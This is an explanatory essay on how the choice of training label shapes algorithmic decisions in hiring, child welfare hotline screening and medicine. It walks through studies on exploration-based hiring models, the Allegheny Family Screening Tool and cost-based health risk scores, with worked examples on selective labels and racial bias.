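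Li and colleagues rejected two easier targets that vendors often use. One is the recruiter's decision to interview, which exists for every applicant. The other is whether the firm hired the person, with everyone who never had an interview counted as a failure. This second target can make a group look better just because recruiters interviewed more of its members. Suppose 100 people apply with one kind of résumé, and recruiters interview ten and hire three. Another 100 apply with a different kind, and recruiters interview 50 and hire five. Among those interviewed, 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second are hired. Counting everyone without an interview as a failure changes the rates to 3 and 5 percent, which puts the second group ahead. They cite work by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showing that both targets tend to produce more bias against racial minorities.

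### Interviewing people to learn about them

The study's first model was an ordinary supervised logistic regression with 106 features. Li and colleagues trained it on the 2,617 people the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had it select as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had. They retrained it after every 100 applicants. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who wasn't, the initial model ranked the hired one higher 64 percent of the time.

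As with bail, a model like this learns little about the people it passes over. The second model used an upper confidence bound, or UCB, a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{P}(Y=1\mid x) + \alpha\,\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

The first term is the same kind of prediction the supervised model makes. In the second, $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant and $V$ adds up how much past cases varied on each feature. The bonus is therefore large for an applicant with unusual features and shrinks as similar cases accumulate. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.96, which makes the score the top of a 95 percent confidence interval.

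Suppose college major is the only feature, and the firm has interviewed 400 statistics majors and hired 48, or 12 percent, and interviewed 20 theater majors and hired two, or 10 percent. A supervised model ranks the statistics majors higher. The standard error of each rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for the statistics majors and 6.7 for the theater majors. The UCB rule adds 1.96 standard errors to each rate, which gives scores of 15.2 and 23.1 percent, so it picks the theater majors.

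Suppose the firm interviews 80 more theater majors. If it has hired seven of the 100 by then, their score falls to 12.0 percent and the rule favors statistics majors again, though some interviews have been wasted. If it has hired 18 of the 100, theater majors are the better choice even without a bonus. A supervised model would have left their score at 10 percent indefinitely, based on 20 interviews.

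| | Recruiters | Supervised model | UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, among those selected for interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people whom the interviewers would hire, and the difference between the two models isn't statistically significant. The models differ much more in whom they would interview. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. The supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the UCB model more than doubled it, though it wasn't designed to increase diversity. The UCB model gave bonuses for features that were rare in the training data, which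 included being Black or Hispanic and some of the features associated with it.

When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the UCB model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried a supervised model with a quota that matched the makeup of the applicant pool. Its hiring rate was only about 10 percent. They attribute this to the quota, which made the model pick a fixed number from each group in every batch, regardless of the batch's strength.

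Exploration suits hiring better than bail, since an exploratory interview takes a few hours of employees' time, while an exploratory release could lead to a crime. But the study only simulated exploration on old records, so if the UCB model selected 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed only five, the researchers could add only those five results to its training data. Neither model showed any sign of learning over the 16 months.

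To see how the models might learn, Li and colleagues altered the data so that Black applicants improved steadily through 2018, until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The UCB model quickly began selecting more of them, but the supervised model took much longer because it had been selecting so few. In other simulations, where minority applicants got worse, the UCB model sharply reduced the number it selected. The 24.3 percent share would therefore last only if the interviewers kept hiring the applicants who made it up.

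### Estimating results for people never interviewed

Li and colleagues dealt with the missing interview results in three ways, each with a different weakness.

The simplest approach was to use only people who had been interviewed. Recruiters had chosen all of them, so to measure which ones recruiters liked most, the researchers trained a third model to copy the recruiters' decisions, much like the "predicted judge" in New York. They then compared the half of interviewees that this copy ranked highest with the half that the supervised model ranked highest. The firm hired 7.5 percent of those whom only the copy placed in the top half, and 16.7 percent of those whom only the supervised model placed there. Overall, interviewees who scored higher with the copy were slightly less likely to be hired.

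Since a copy keeps any consistent mistakes, this result suggests that the recruiters were wrong about which résumés the interviewers would like. It could also mean that the recruiters had already screened out all the hopeless applicants, in which case their preferences might predict little among those who were left.

The second method brings back the applicants whom recruiters rejected, by giving more weight to the interviewees who resemble them. If recruiters interviewed one in five people of a kind that the model would select, each such interviewee counts five times:

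$$\text{estimated hiring rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected by both}} \frac{Y_i}{P(\text{recruiter interviews}\mid x_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the model selects. This method produced the 32 and 27 percent in the table. It works only if recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data, an assumption that would be wrong for skilled bail judges. The assumption is more believable here, because these recruiters never met the applicants and the firm's software generally hid cover letters and the layout of résumés. But they did see the name of each applicant's university, while the model had only its rank and region.

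The researchers could partly check the assumption, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting talent, the stricter ones should have sent better candidates to interview. Instead, the people chosen by lenient recruiters did as well or very slightly better.

The third method uses the same differences in strictness but doesn't need the assumption. It compares applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter happened to be lenient. Among these borderline applicants, the firm hired 8.5 percent of those the supervised model scored above the median and 5.6 percent of those it scored below. For the UCB model, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 percent. Both gaps favor the models, but they are about as large as their margins of error (the standard errors of the individual rates are 1.2 to 2.6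 points). The most cautious method therefore gives the weakest support for the models, and the claim that a model could triple the firm's hiring rate depends on the reweighting.

### How "hired" differs from "did well"

In all of these figures, a hire counts as a success. A recruiter who deliberately passed over people who interview well in favor of people who work well would look bad by this measure. Li and colleagues could test this only on a small sample. All 48,719 people who applied in 2016 and 2017 had a recruiter's decision on file, but only 2,617 had an interview and 296 had a job rating. Labels closer to what the employer wants cover fewer people, and those people have passed more rounds of selection.

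The firm's midyear reviews rated employees below average, average or above average. The 296 ratings were too few to train a good model, so the researchers checked whether each existing model's scores predicted how well the people hired performed. The table gives the regression coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the model learned from | Top rating (180 people) | Promotion (233 people) |
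|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' interview decisions | −0.28 (0.12) | −0.10 (0.08) |
| Hires, supervised | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| Offers, supervised | 0.17 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Hires, UCB | 0.04 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.06) |
| Offers, UCB | 0.16 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.06) |

The model trained to copy the recruiters did worst in both columns. The people it ranked highest were less likely to get a top rating, so we see no sign that recruiters were giving up easy hires to get better workers. The models trained on the interviewers' verdicts did somewhat better, but most of their coefficients are hard to distinguish from zero. About 13 percent of employees got a top rating and 8 percent of hires got a promotion, which implies roughly 23 and 19 people in these samples. This evidence is enough to cast doubt on the recruiters' judgment, but not to show that the interviewers' votes predict good work.

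A job rating comes from someone who has seen the employee work, whereas an interviewer has seen only a few hours of conversation. But Li and colleagues warn that performance reviews are open to the same biases as hiring decisions. They cite research by Alan Benson and colleagues, who found that managers wrongly rated women as having less potential. A model trained on such ratings would learn to underrate women. Promotions have a similar weakness, since managers decide those too.

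Some employers have records that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how long people stayed in the job. The Quartz article *Algorithms make better hiring decisions than humans* reported on a study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li that used this measure. A test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red. Greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows stayed 17 days longer than reds. When managers overruled the test, the people they hired tended to leave sooner and weren't more productive while they stayed.

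Sales figures are closer still to what an employer wants. In *Decision Traces*, Shafiq (2026) linked the résumés of 10,765 insurance agents hired between 2022 and 2025 to their later sales. Shafiq works for a company that sells the scoring software used in the study. Of 3,597 résumé keywords with enough data, none predicted that an agent would reach the insurer's sales threshold, after a strict correction for testing so many keywords. Thirty predicted that an agent would miss it. Agents whose résumés showed insurance experience reached the threshold 28.0 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for other agents. Shafiq calculates that requiring such experience would have excluded 2,863 agents who reached the threshold and brought in $17.7 million of annual premium credit.

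Insurance experience can look harmful in the sales data even if it helps people sell insurance, because the data include only people whom the insurer hired. Suppose 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced people apply, and 40 of the experienced and 20 of the inexperienced would sell well. The insurer hires all the experienced applicants on the strength of their résumés, but only the 25 inexperienced applicants who impress in the interview, 15 of whom sell well. Among the people it hired, 40 percent of the experienced and 60 percent of the inexperienced sell well, although experience doubled an applicant's chance of success. A model trained on this insurer's sales records would learn to avoid experienced applicants. The same effect could explain part of the negative link between recruiters' preferences and job ratings in the table above.

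Shafiq's finding shows that the keywords are little use for ranking people who have already been through the rest of the insurer's hiring process. But the evidence for the alternative is thin. Agents with none of the usual keywords but a high score from the company's software reached the threshold 33.7 percent of the time, about one point above the average for all agents. A separate personality test did better, but only 229 of the people who took it had worked there long enough to be counted, and managers had chosen whether to use it.

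Randomization avoids the problem of seeing results only for the people someone chose. In the field experiment in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a large company trained a model to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews, then let the model overrule experienced screeners in randomly chosen cases. The company therefore interviewed people whom the screeners would have rejected, and could observe results that Li and colleagues had to estimate. In *Hiring on Soft Skills or Qualifications*, Garlick (2026) registered a follow-up to an experiment that varied how much weight a large online jobs platform's recommendation algorithm gave to different hiring criteria. The follow-up will measure retention, performance and wages.

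Better information can also improve results when the target stays the same. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes a project in which an AI voice agent interviewed applicants and human recruiters made every final decision. These interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting work and 16 percent higher retention after 30 days. The increase in offers might only mean that the recruiters liked what they heard, but retention doesn't depend on their opinion. However, 30 days is a short test.

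An employer could also learn about job performance directly by hiring people it is unsure about and watching how they do, though this costs much more than an interview. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of hiring temporary workers. One firm keeps revising its workforce as it sees what each worker produces, while the other pays for screening once, hires the top scorers and never updates. Which firm does better depends on the correlation between screening scores and true productivity, which an employer can't know unless it has at some point hired people with low scores.

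Many employers now give résumés to a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. They no longer need a label for training, but they still need one to check whether the model chooses well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that auditors lack a large set of résumés that has a known correct ranking and that developers haven't already used to train the models. They propose a way to audit these systems without one.

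## Child welfare calls: family separations or call workers' decisions

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. The large majority of calls allege neither, and these mostly concern milder neglect. For these calls, a call worker and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they closed 52 percent of them without an investigation. An investigator may find nothing wrong, offer the family services, or conclude that the child isn't safe at home, in which case a court can order the child placed in foster care.

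Since August 2016, the call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores each call from 1 to 20. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated model of its kind in child protection. The tool uses county records about everyone named in the call, including earlier reports, jail time and juvenile probation. The worker still decides, but an investigation is the default if the score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under. A supervisor who overrides the default must give written reasons.

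### Why the county chose removal

The ideal training data would come from children whom the county left alone after a call, so that researchers could see which of them came to harm. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who built the tool, point out in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) that no such data exist, because the county investigates about half the calls and then acts on what it finds. They considered several substitutes. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but between April 2010 and February 2015 only 21 occurred more than 50 days after a call. Workers had closed ten of those 21 calls. Substantiation, an official finding that maltreatment took place, had no very meaningful definition for the calls that workers were free to close. That left another call about the same child and the child's removal from home,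 both of which the county recorded reliably.

The first version of the tool predicted both repeat calls and removals, and showed the worker whichever score was higher. The second version, introduced in November 2018, predicts only removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that repeated calls may just mean that the parents are fighting over custody, and that calls are the most racially lopsided step in the process. The repeat-call scores also added nothing to the removal scores when the researchers compared both with hospital records of injuries. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the new target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

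Removal is also an attractive target because call workers don't decide it. Investigators work from different offices and never see the score, and a judge has to order the removal, so a high score can't directly cause the event it predicts. It can do so indirectly by prompting an investigation, because investigators are more likely to find grounds for removal in a home they visit. In the years before the tool, 13 percent of children in investigated calls were in foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of children in closed calls. Some of that gap reflects the workers' skill at recognizing danger, but the investigations themselves may also contribute to it.

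A removal is a realized outcome of the call worker's decision, but it is also a recorded decision about the child. The tool's developers acknowledge the concern that it may predict how the child welfare system will respond to a family rather than whether the child will come to harm. They tested this in 2019 against records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. Children with high-risk calls had 1.46 times the odds of an abusive injury and 1.73 times the odds of any injury. For cancer, which neglect doesn't cause, the odds ratio was 1.23, too close to 1 to count as a link.

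This is fair evidence that the scores track real harm, but it is weaker within racial groups. The ratio for abusive injury was only 1.23 for Black children. It was 1.60 for other children, but their ratio for cancer was 1.68, which suggests that their scores may partly track hospital visits in general, though the cancer estimate is imprecise. A Danish study, *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, found that the scores of a model trained on removals also correlated with later crime, poor health and absence from school. The study does not claim that the model predicts maltreatment, because it had no way to observe maltreatment.

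### Two models and three results

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) compared the two possible targets using the county's data on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each call. They trained one model to predict removal, as the county does, and another to predict whether the call worker would investigate. They then checked how well each model picked out calls that led to a removal, a substantiated claim, or an offer of services for the family.

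The outcome-trained model was better at identifying removals and caught some that the judgment-trained model missed. This is unsurprising, since it was trained on removals. The judgment-trained model was better at identifying substantiated claims and services. This result is more informative, because neither model was trained on substantiations or services.

A model trained on removals can misrank families when help prevents a removal. Suppose 100 calls with identical files each describe a toddler whose parents are addicted to opioids. Workers investigate all 100 and find 60 children in danger. Fifty of those families accept treatment and keep the child, and a court removes the children of the other ten. Another 100 calls concern families with long criminal records but vaguer allegations. Workers investigate 50 of these and find eight children in danger, and a court removes six. A model trained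 on removals among investigated families gives the first file a risk of 10 percent and the second 12 percent, so it ranks the second as more dangerous. A model trained on the workers' decisions to investigate gives them 100 and 50 percent, which is the correct order.

The evidence from Allegheny doesn't establish that this happened. Substantiation and services are themselves decisions by child welfare staff, and they follow only when a call worker has chosen to investigate. If call workers and investigators share a view of which families need attention, a model of call workers' decisions will predict investigators' decisions even where both groups are mistaken. So the comparison shows that professionals consistently respond to something that removal doesn't capture, which may or may not be danger to the child.

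### Calls that nobody investigates

Training on outcomes also suffers from missing data, especially where the experts are most certain. If workers close every call of one kind, the data contain no outcomes for such calls, just as bail records contain none for a charge on which every judge detains. Reweighting can't fill this gap, because there are no similar cases to weight more heavily. The model can only extrapolate from the calls that workers did investigate. It may have learned from those that children are often removed from families in which a relative has a jail record, and so give a high score to a trivial complaint about such a family.

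De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions, which exist for every call. They then added the calls with less than a 5 percent predicted chance of an investigation to the training data, as if the outcome were known to be "no removal".

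On the real Allegheny data this made almost no difference, because workers were seldom that predictable about closing a call. To see what would happen if they were, the researchers altered the record of every call whose predicted chance of an investigation was 90 percent or less, marking the call as closed and the child as safe. A model trained only on the remaining outcomes did badly on the closed calls, and a test on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. Because the researchers assumed that workers were right about every call they closed, the experiment shows how serious the gap can be but not whether workers' decisions deserve trust.

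### Inferring agreement from single decisions

The later study extends the idea to calls that workers agree they should investigate, which were much more common in Allegheny. Unlike the first version, it also addresses the problem that only one worker handled each call. Even if a model predicts that worker's decision with high confidence, nobody knows whether a second worker would have agreed.

Suppose the records contain 40 calls of one kind, and workers investigated 39 of them. If ten workers handled four calls each, this is good evidence of agreement. If one worker handled 36, it mostly shows that this person has a firm habit. With identical calls, a researcher could simply count. With 800 variables hardly any two calls are identical, so De-Arteaga and colleagues needed a substitute for counting. The 2021 preprint of the study sets out the method, which runs roughly as follows:

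1. Train a model on all the calls to predict the worker's decision, $D$, from the file, $x$.
2. Keep the calls for which the predicted chance of an investigation, $\hat p(x)$, is close to 0 or 1.
3. For each of these, estimate how much every past decision contributed to the prediction, and add up the contributions worker by worker.
4. Treat the workers as agreeing if many of them contributed and they pushed the prediction in the same direction.
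5. Use the worker's decision as the label for calls that pass, and the recorded outcome for the rest. Train the final model on these combined labels.

The third step relies on influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training case counted slightly more. In its standard form, the influence of a past case $z$ on the prediction for $x$ is

$$I(z,x) = -\,\nabla_\theta\, \hat p(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z)$$

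Here $\theta$ is the model's internal numbers and $\ell(z)$ is its error on the past case. The last factor gives the direction in which that case shifts the internal numbers, $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain them, and the first factor converts the shift into a change in the prediction. This calculation avoids retraining the model once for every case left out.

The table shows three invented calls that get the same prediction, with the total influence of four workers on each.

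| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Worker D | Label to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | decision, because all four push the same way |
| Call 2 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | outcome, because this is one worker's habit |
| Call 3 | +9 | +7 | −3 | −1 | outcome, because the workers disagree |

In the Allegheny data, the combined labels helped the model recognize high-risk calls that workers took seriously but the removal target only partly captured. The published version of the study reports that the combined labels gave better predictions than either target alone.

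The researchers also ran simulations in a clinical setting. They defined the construct themselves, so they could measure each model against it directly, which is impossible with real child welfare records. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model trained on the combined target scored about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the model trained on outcomes alone. When the researchers gave all the experts the same absolute bias, so that every expert always misjudged the affected cases, the AUC of the model trained on the combined target fell to about 0.60.

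Such a bias can do this much damage without affecting most cases. If the experts always dismissed a type of case that made up 30 percent of the true ones, and the model learned to rank those cases below all others, it would get every comparison involving them wrong. Even if it got 86 percent of the other comparisons right, its AUC would be 0.7 × 0.86, or 0.60. A model trained only on outcomes would stay near 0.80, provided that outcomes existed for every case, because it learns nothing from the experts.

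### When agreement is a sign of being right

The method assumes that experts who agree are probably correct. The assumption is very safe if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of $n$ workers errs on a call with probability $e$, and that on a share $c$ of calls some common cause makes all of them err together. The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is then

$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,e^{n}}{c + (1-c)\,\bigl[e^{n} + (1-e)^{n}\bigr]}$$

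If five workers each err independently on 20 percent of calls, only 0.1 percent of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. If they also share a mistake on 5 percent of calls, 14 percent are wrong. Requiring ten workers to agree raises this to 33 percent, because independent mistakes prevent many unanimous correct verdicts, while shared errors stay unanimous. These figures exaggerate the danger, since real calls vary in difficulty and workers rarely err on the easy ones, but requiring more agreement still can't remove a shared bias.

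There is reason to expect hotline workers to make the same mistakes. People who judge similar cases can correct one another's errors if they find out what happened, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call workers didn't learn the outcomes of calls, whether they closed them or passed them on for investigation. Workers in that position can all keep the same wrong belief for years. Workers can also agree because the law obliges them all to send abuse allegations to an investigator, whatever they think of a particular call.

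One tendency Allegheny's workers shared was to investigate calls about Black children more often. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, workers were about 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. Because this bias is far from absolute, a method that uses only nearly certain decisions would ignore most of the calls the bias affects. The bias could still distort labels near the cutoff. For example, if workers investigate 88 percent of a certain type of call about white children and 97 percent of the matching calls about Black children, a cutoff of 95 percent would give only the calls about Black children the label "investigate".

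Training on removals instead wouldn't eliminate the problem, because other professionals decide whether to remove a child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Call workers accounted for at most 19 percent of that disparity, and other steps in the process accounted for the rest. A model trained on removals learns from the results of all these steps.

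Learning from workers' decisions can make sense even if workers are sometimes wrong. Workers hear the allegation, which the first version of the tool did not use. They can also recognize some bad scores. When a fault temporarily made the tool display incorrect scores, workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggested using their method as a check when nobody knows whether workers' agreement reflects expertise. If the model of outcomes and the model of decisions give very different scores to calls that workers confidently close, one of the two models must be wrong. Finding out which would require independent evidence, such as investigations of a small random sample of the calls that all workers would close.

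### The tool in use

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services' page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the construct of interest, but the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe as the most recent still predicts court-ordered removal. The page's wording therefore obscures the gap between harm and removal, which De-Arteaga and colleagues set out to narrow.

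The main public worry has been race. In 2022 the Associated Press questioned the reliability of tools like Allegheny's and whether they could harden racial disparities, and noted that Illinois had dropped its own. Later evidence suggests that Allegheny's tool reduced disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared calls from before and after August 2016 and found that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The effects were concentrated among high-scoring calls, for which an investigation is often the default. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of an earlier evaluation that the county commissioned, also reported smaller racial differences.

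Two of the three researchers on the 2026 study helped build the tool. The researchers also report that workers made fewer mistakes of both kinds, for both Black and white children, but they define a mistake by whether a removal followed. This shows that workers became better at anticipating removals, but it can't show whether removal was the right thing to anticipate.

Workers don't follow the scores closely. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision, explaining that the algorithm relied heavily on past records and did not account for context. They did not object in principle to using such a tool.

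In 2018, De-Arteaga and her coauthors hoped that training on experts' confident decisions would build trust, because the model would contradict workers less often when they felt sure. It probably would, but a score that matches what every worker already thinks can't improve the decision. On those calls, the combined target mainly keeps the tool from giving bad advice. Any improvement on the workers' own judgment has to come from the calls on which they disagree, where the model still learns from removals.

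The most direct evidence that such tools protect children comes from hospital visits for injuries, which child welfare staff don't decide. In a randomized trial in Colorado, described by Rittenhouse and colleagues, Grimon and Mills (2022) gave workers access to a similar tool's scores for some calls but not others. Access to the scores reduced the number of children who later went to the hospital with injuries. The results suggested that workers weren't simply deferring to the score, and that having it freed them to concentrate on other details of the allegation.

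## Medicine: past costs, radiologists' grades and patients' pain

American hospitals and insurers have plenty of data on both past outcomes and expert judgments. Insurers record what each patient's care cost, and radiologists grade X-rays on standard scales. Two studies, one on each kind of data, found that relying on it had failed Black patients. In the first, a company trained its model on past costs, and the model picked the wrong people for extra help. In the second, the radiologists' grades were at fault, and researchers did better by asking patients how much their knees hurt.

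### Predicting cost in place of need

Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

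The software uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, with age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It sent scores above the 55th percentile to the patient's doctor, who considered whether the program would help.

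Cost seemed a reasonable target because sicker people generally use more care and the programs are partly meant to save money. Insurers also record costs for everyone they cover, so missing outcomes are rarely a problem, unlike in bail and hiring. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it too scored them on how well they predicted cost.

The software predicted cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for insured patients, 43,539 of them white and 6,079 Black. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results were consistent with these diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes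 and worse kidney function.

Suppose two patients have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. One sees a specialist every few months and has a planned operation, and this care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from the clinic and can't get time off work, so she misses most appointments and makes one trip to the emergency room, and her care costs $8,000. A third patient has only two of the conditions but keeps every appointment, and that care also costs $8,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give the second and third patients the same score, although the second is sicker.

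Obermeyer and colleagues point to causes like these, as well as mistrust and doctors' biases. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. The bills fit this account, since Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

Black patients' care cost an average of $8,442 a year, which was $1,801, or about 18 percent, less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If cost rises in proportion to illness, a Black patient whose care costs the same as a white patient's is about 21 percent sicker (1/0.824 ≈ 1.21). By this rough calculation, the cost difference accounts for most of the 26 percent gap at the cutoff.

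To measure the effect on enrollment, the researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same inputs, changing only the label. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

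| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and only somewhat worse on the other two. Overall accuracy would give a developer no strong reason to prefer one model, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

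The last label has a milder form of the same fault. A condition counts only if a doctor has seen the patient and recorded it, so people who get less care may also have fewer recorded illnesses. If so, the true gap in health is larger than the one the study measured. Need is also a stand-in for benefit. A health system wants to enroll the people whom the program would help most, which depends on how each person would do with and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems get around this problem by assuming that the neediest people benefit most.

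The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the study reports no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on eligibility rules and on where a patient's doctor worked.

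After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. As of 2019, they hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

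The study also gave researchers a standard example of what they now call label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses it to explain why evaluators should ask whether a model's target is a fair proxy for patients' needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* observed in 2024 that the field still had no agreed quantitative method for testing whether models in use would widen health disparities. Testing a model against its own label isn't enough, since the cost model passed that test for both races.

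### Grading knees by how much they hurt

Two members of the same team later contributed to a 2021 study in which the faulty target was an expert's grade. Osteoarthritis wears down the knee joint and affects more than a tenth of people over 60. Radiologists rate its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report far more knee pain than others, and most of the gap remains when researchers compare patients with the same grade. Earlier research had therefore tended to attribute the gap to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade might also miss painful damage inside the knee.

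The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each patient had filled in a questionnaire that scores the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone and tested it on 1,295 patients kept out of the training data.

A pain score is a patient's report of the construct, pain, which only the patient can feel. It isn't an expert assessment, and it isn't quite a realized outcome either, because the patient gives it at around the time of the X-ray.

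The researchers did not throw away the radiologists' work. They trained the network to reduce this error:

$$(Y-\hat Y)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{19}\bigl(C_j-\hat C_j\bigr)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the pain score, the $C_j$ are 19 features, including the overall grade, that radiologists had rated on the same image, and $\lambda$ sets how much those ratings count. Symbols with hats are the network's predictions. The ratings steered the network toward medically relevant parts of the image, but the researchers chose between versions of the network only by their error in predicting pain.

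They then measured the gap in pain between groups, first without adjusting for severity and then among patients with equal severity on each measure.

| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | At equal radiologists' grades | At equal network scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
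| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The researchers also trained the same type of network to predict the radiologists' grade, though only to check their software. The network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the grade and performed at least as well as earlier models built to predict it. But the grade accounts for only 10 percent of the variation in pain, so even a model that predicted the grade perfectly would account for no more of that variation.

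More radiologists would not have helped much either. *Detection and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* points out that even specialists find neighboring grades hard to tell apart, and averaging several readers' grades would reduce that noise. But readers who all apply the same scale correctly will all leave out the damage that the scale doesn't cover, much as hotline workers can all make the same mistake.

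### Is pain too subjective to train on?

Two people with identical knees can give different answers on a pain questionnaire. Random differences of this kind do little harm to training, though they may be one reason the network's scores account for only 16 percent of the variation in pain.

A consistent difference between groups is more worrying. Suppose Black patients reported ten points more pain than others for knees in the same condition, and the network could detect race from an X-ray. It would learn to predict more pain for Black patients, and adjusting for its scores would shrink the racial gap even though nobody had found a physical cause. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on how medical-image models pick up misleading cues, cites evidence that software can recover demographic traits from radiology images.

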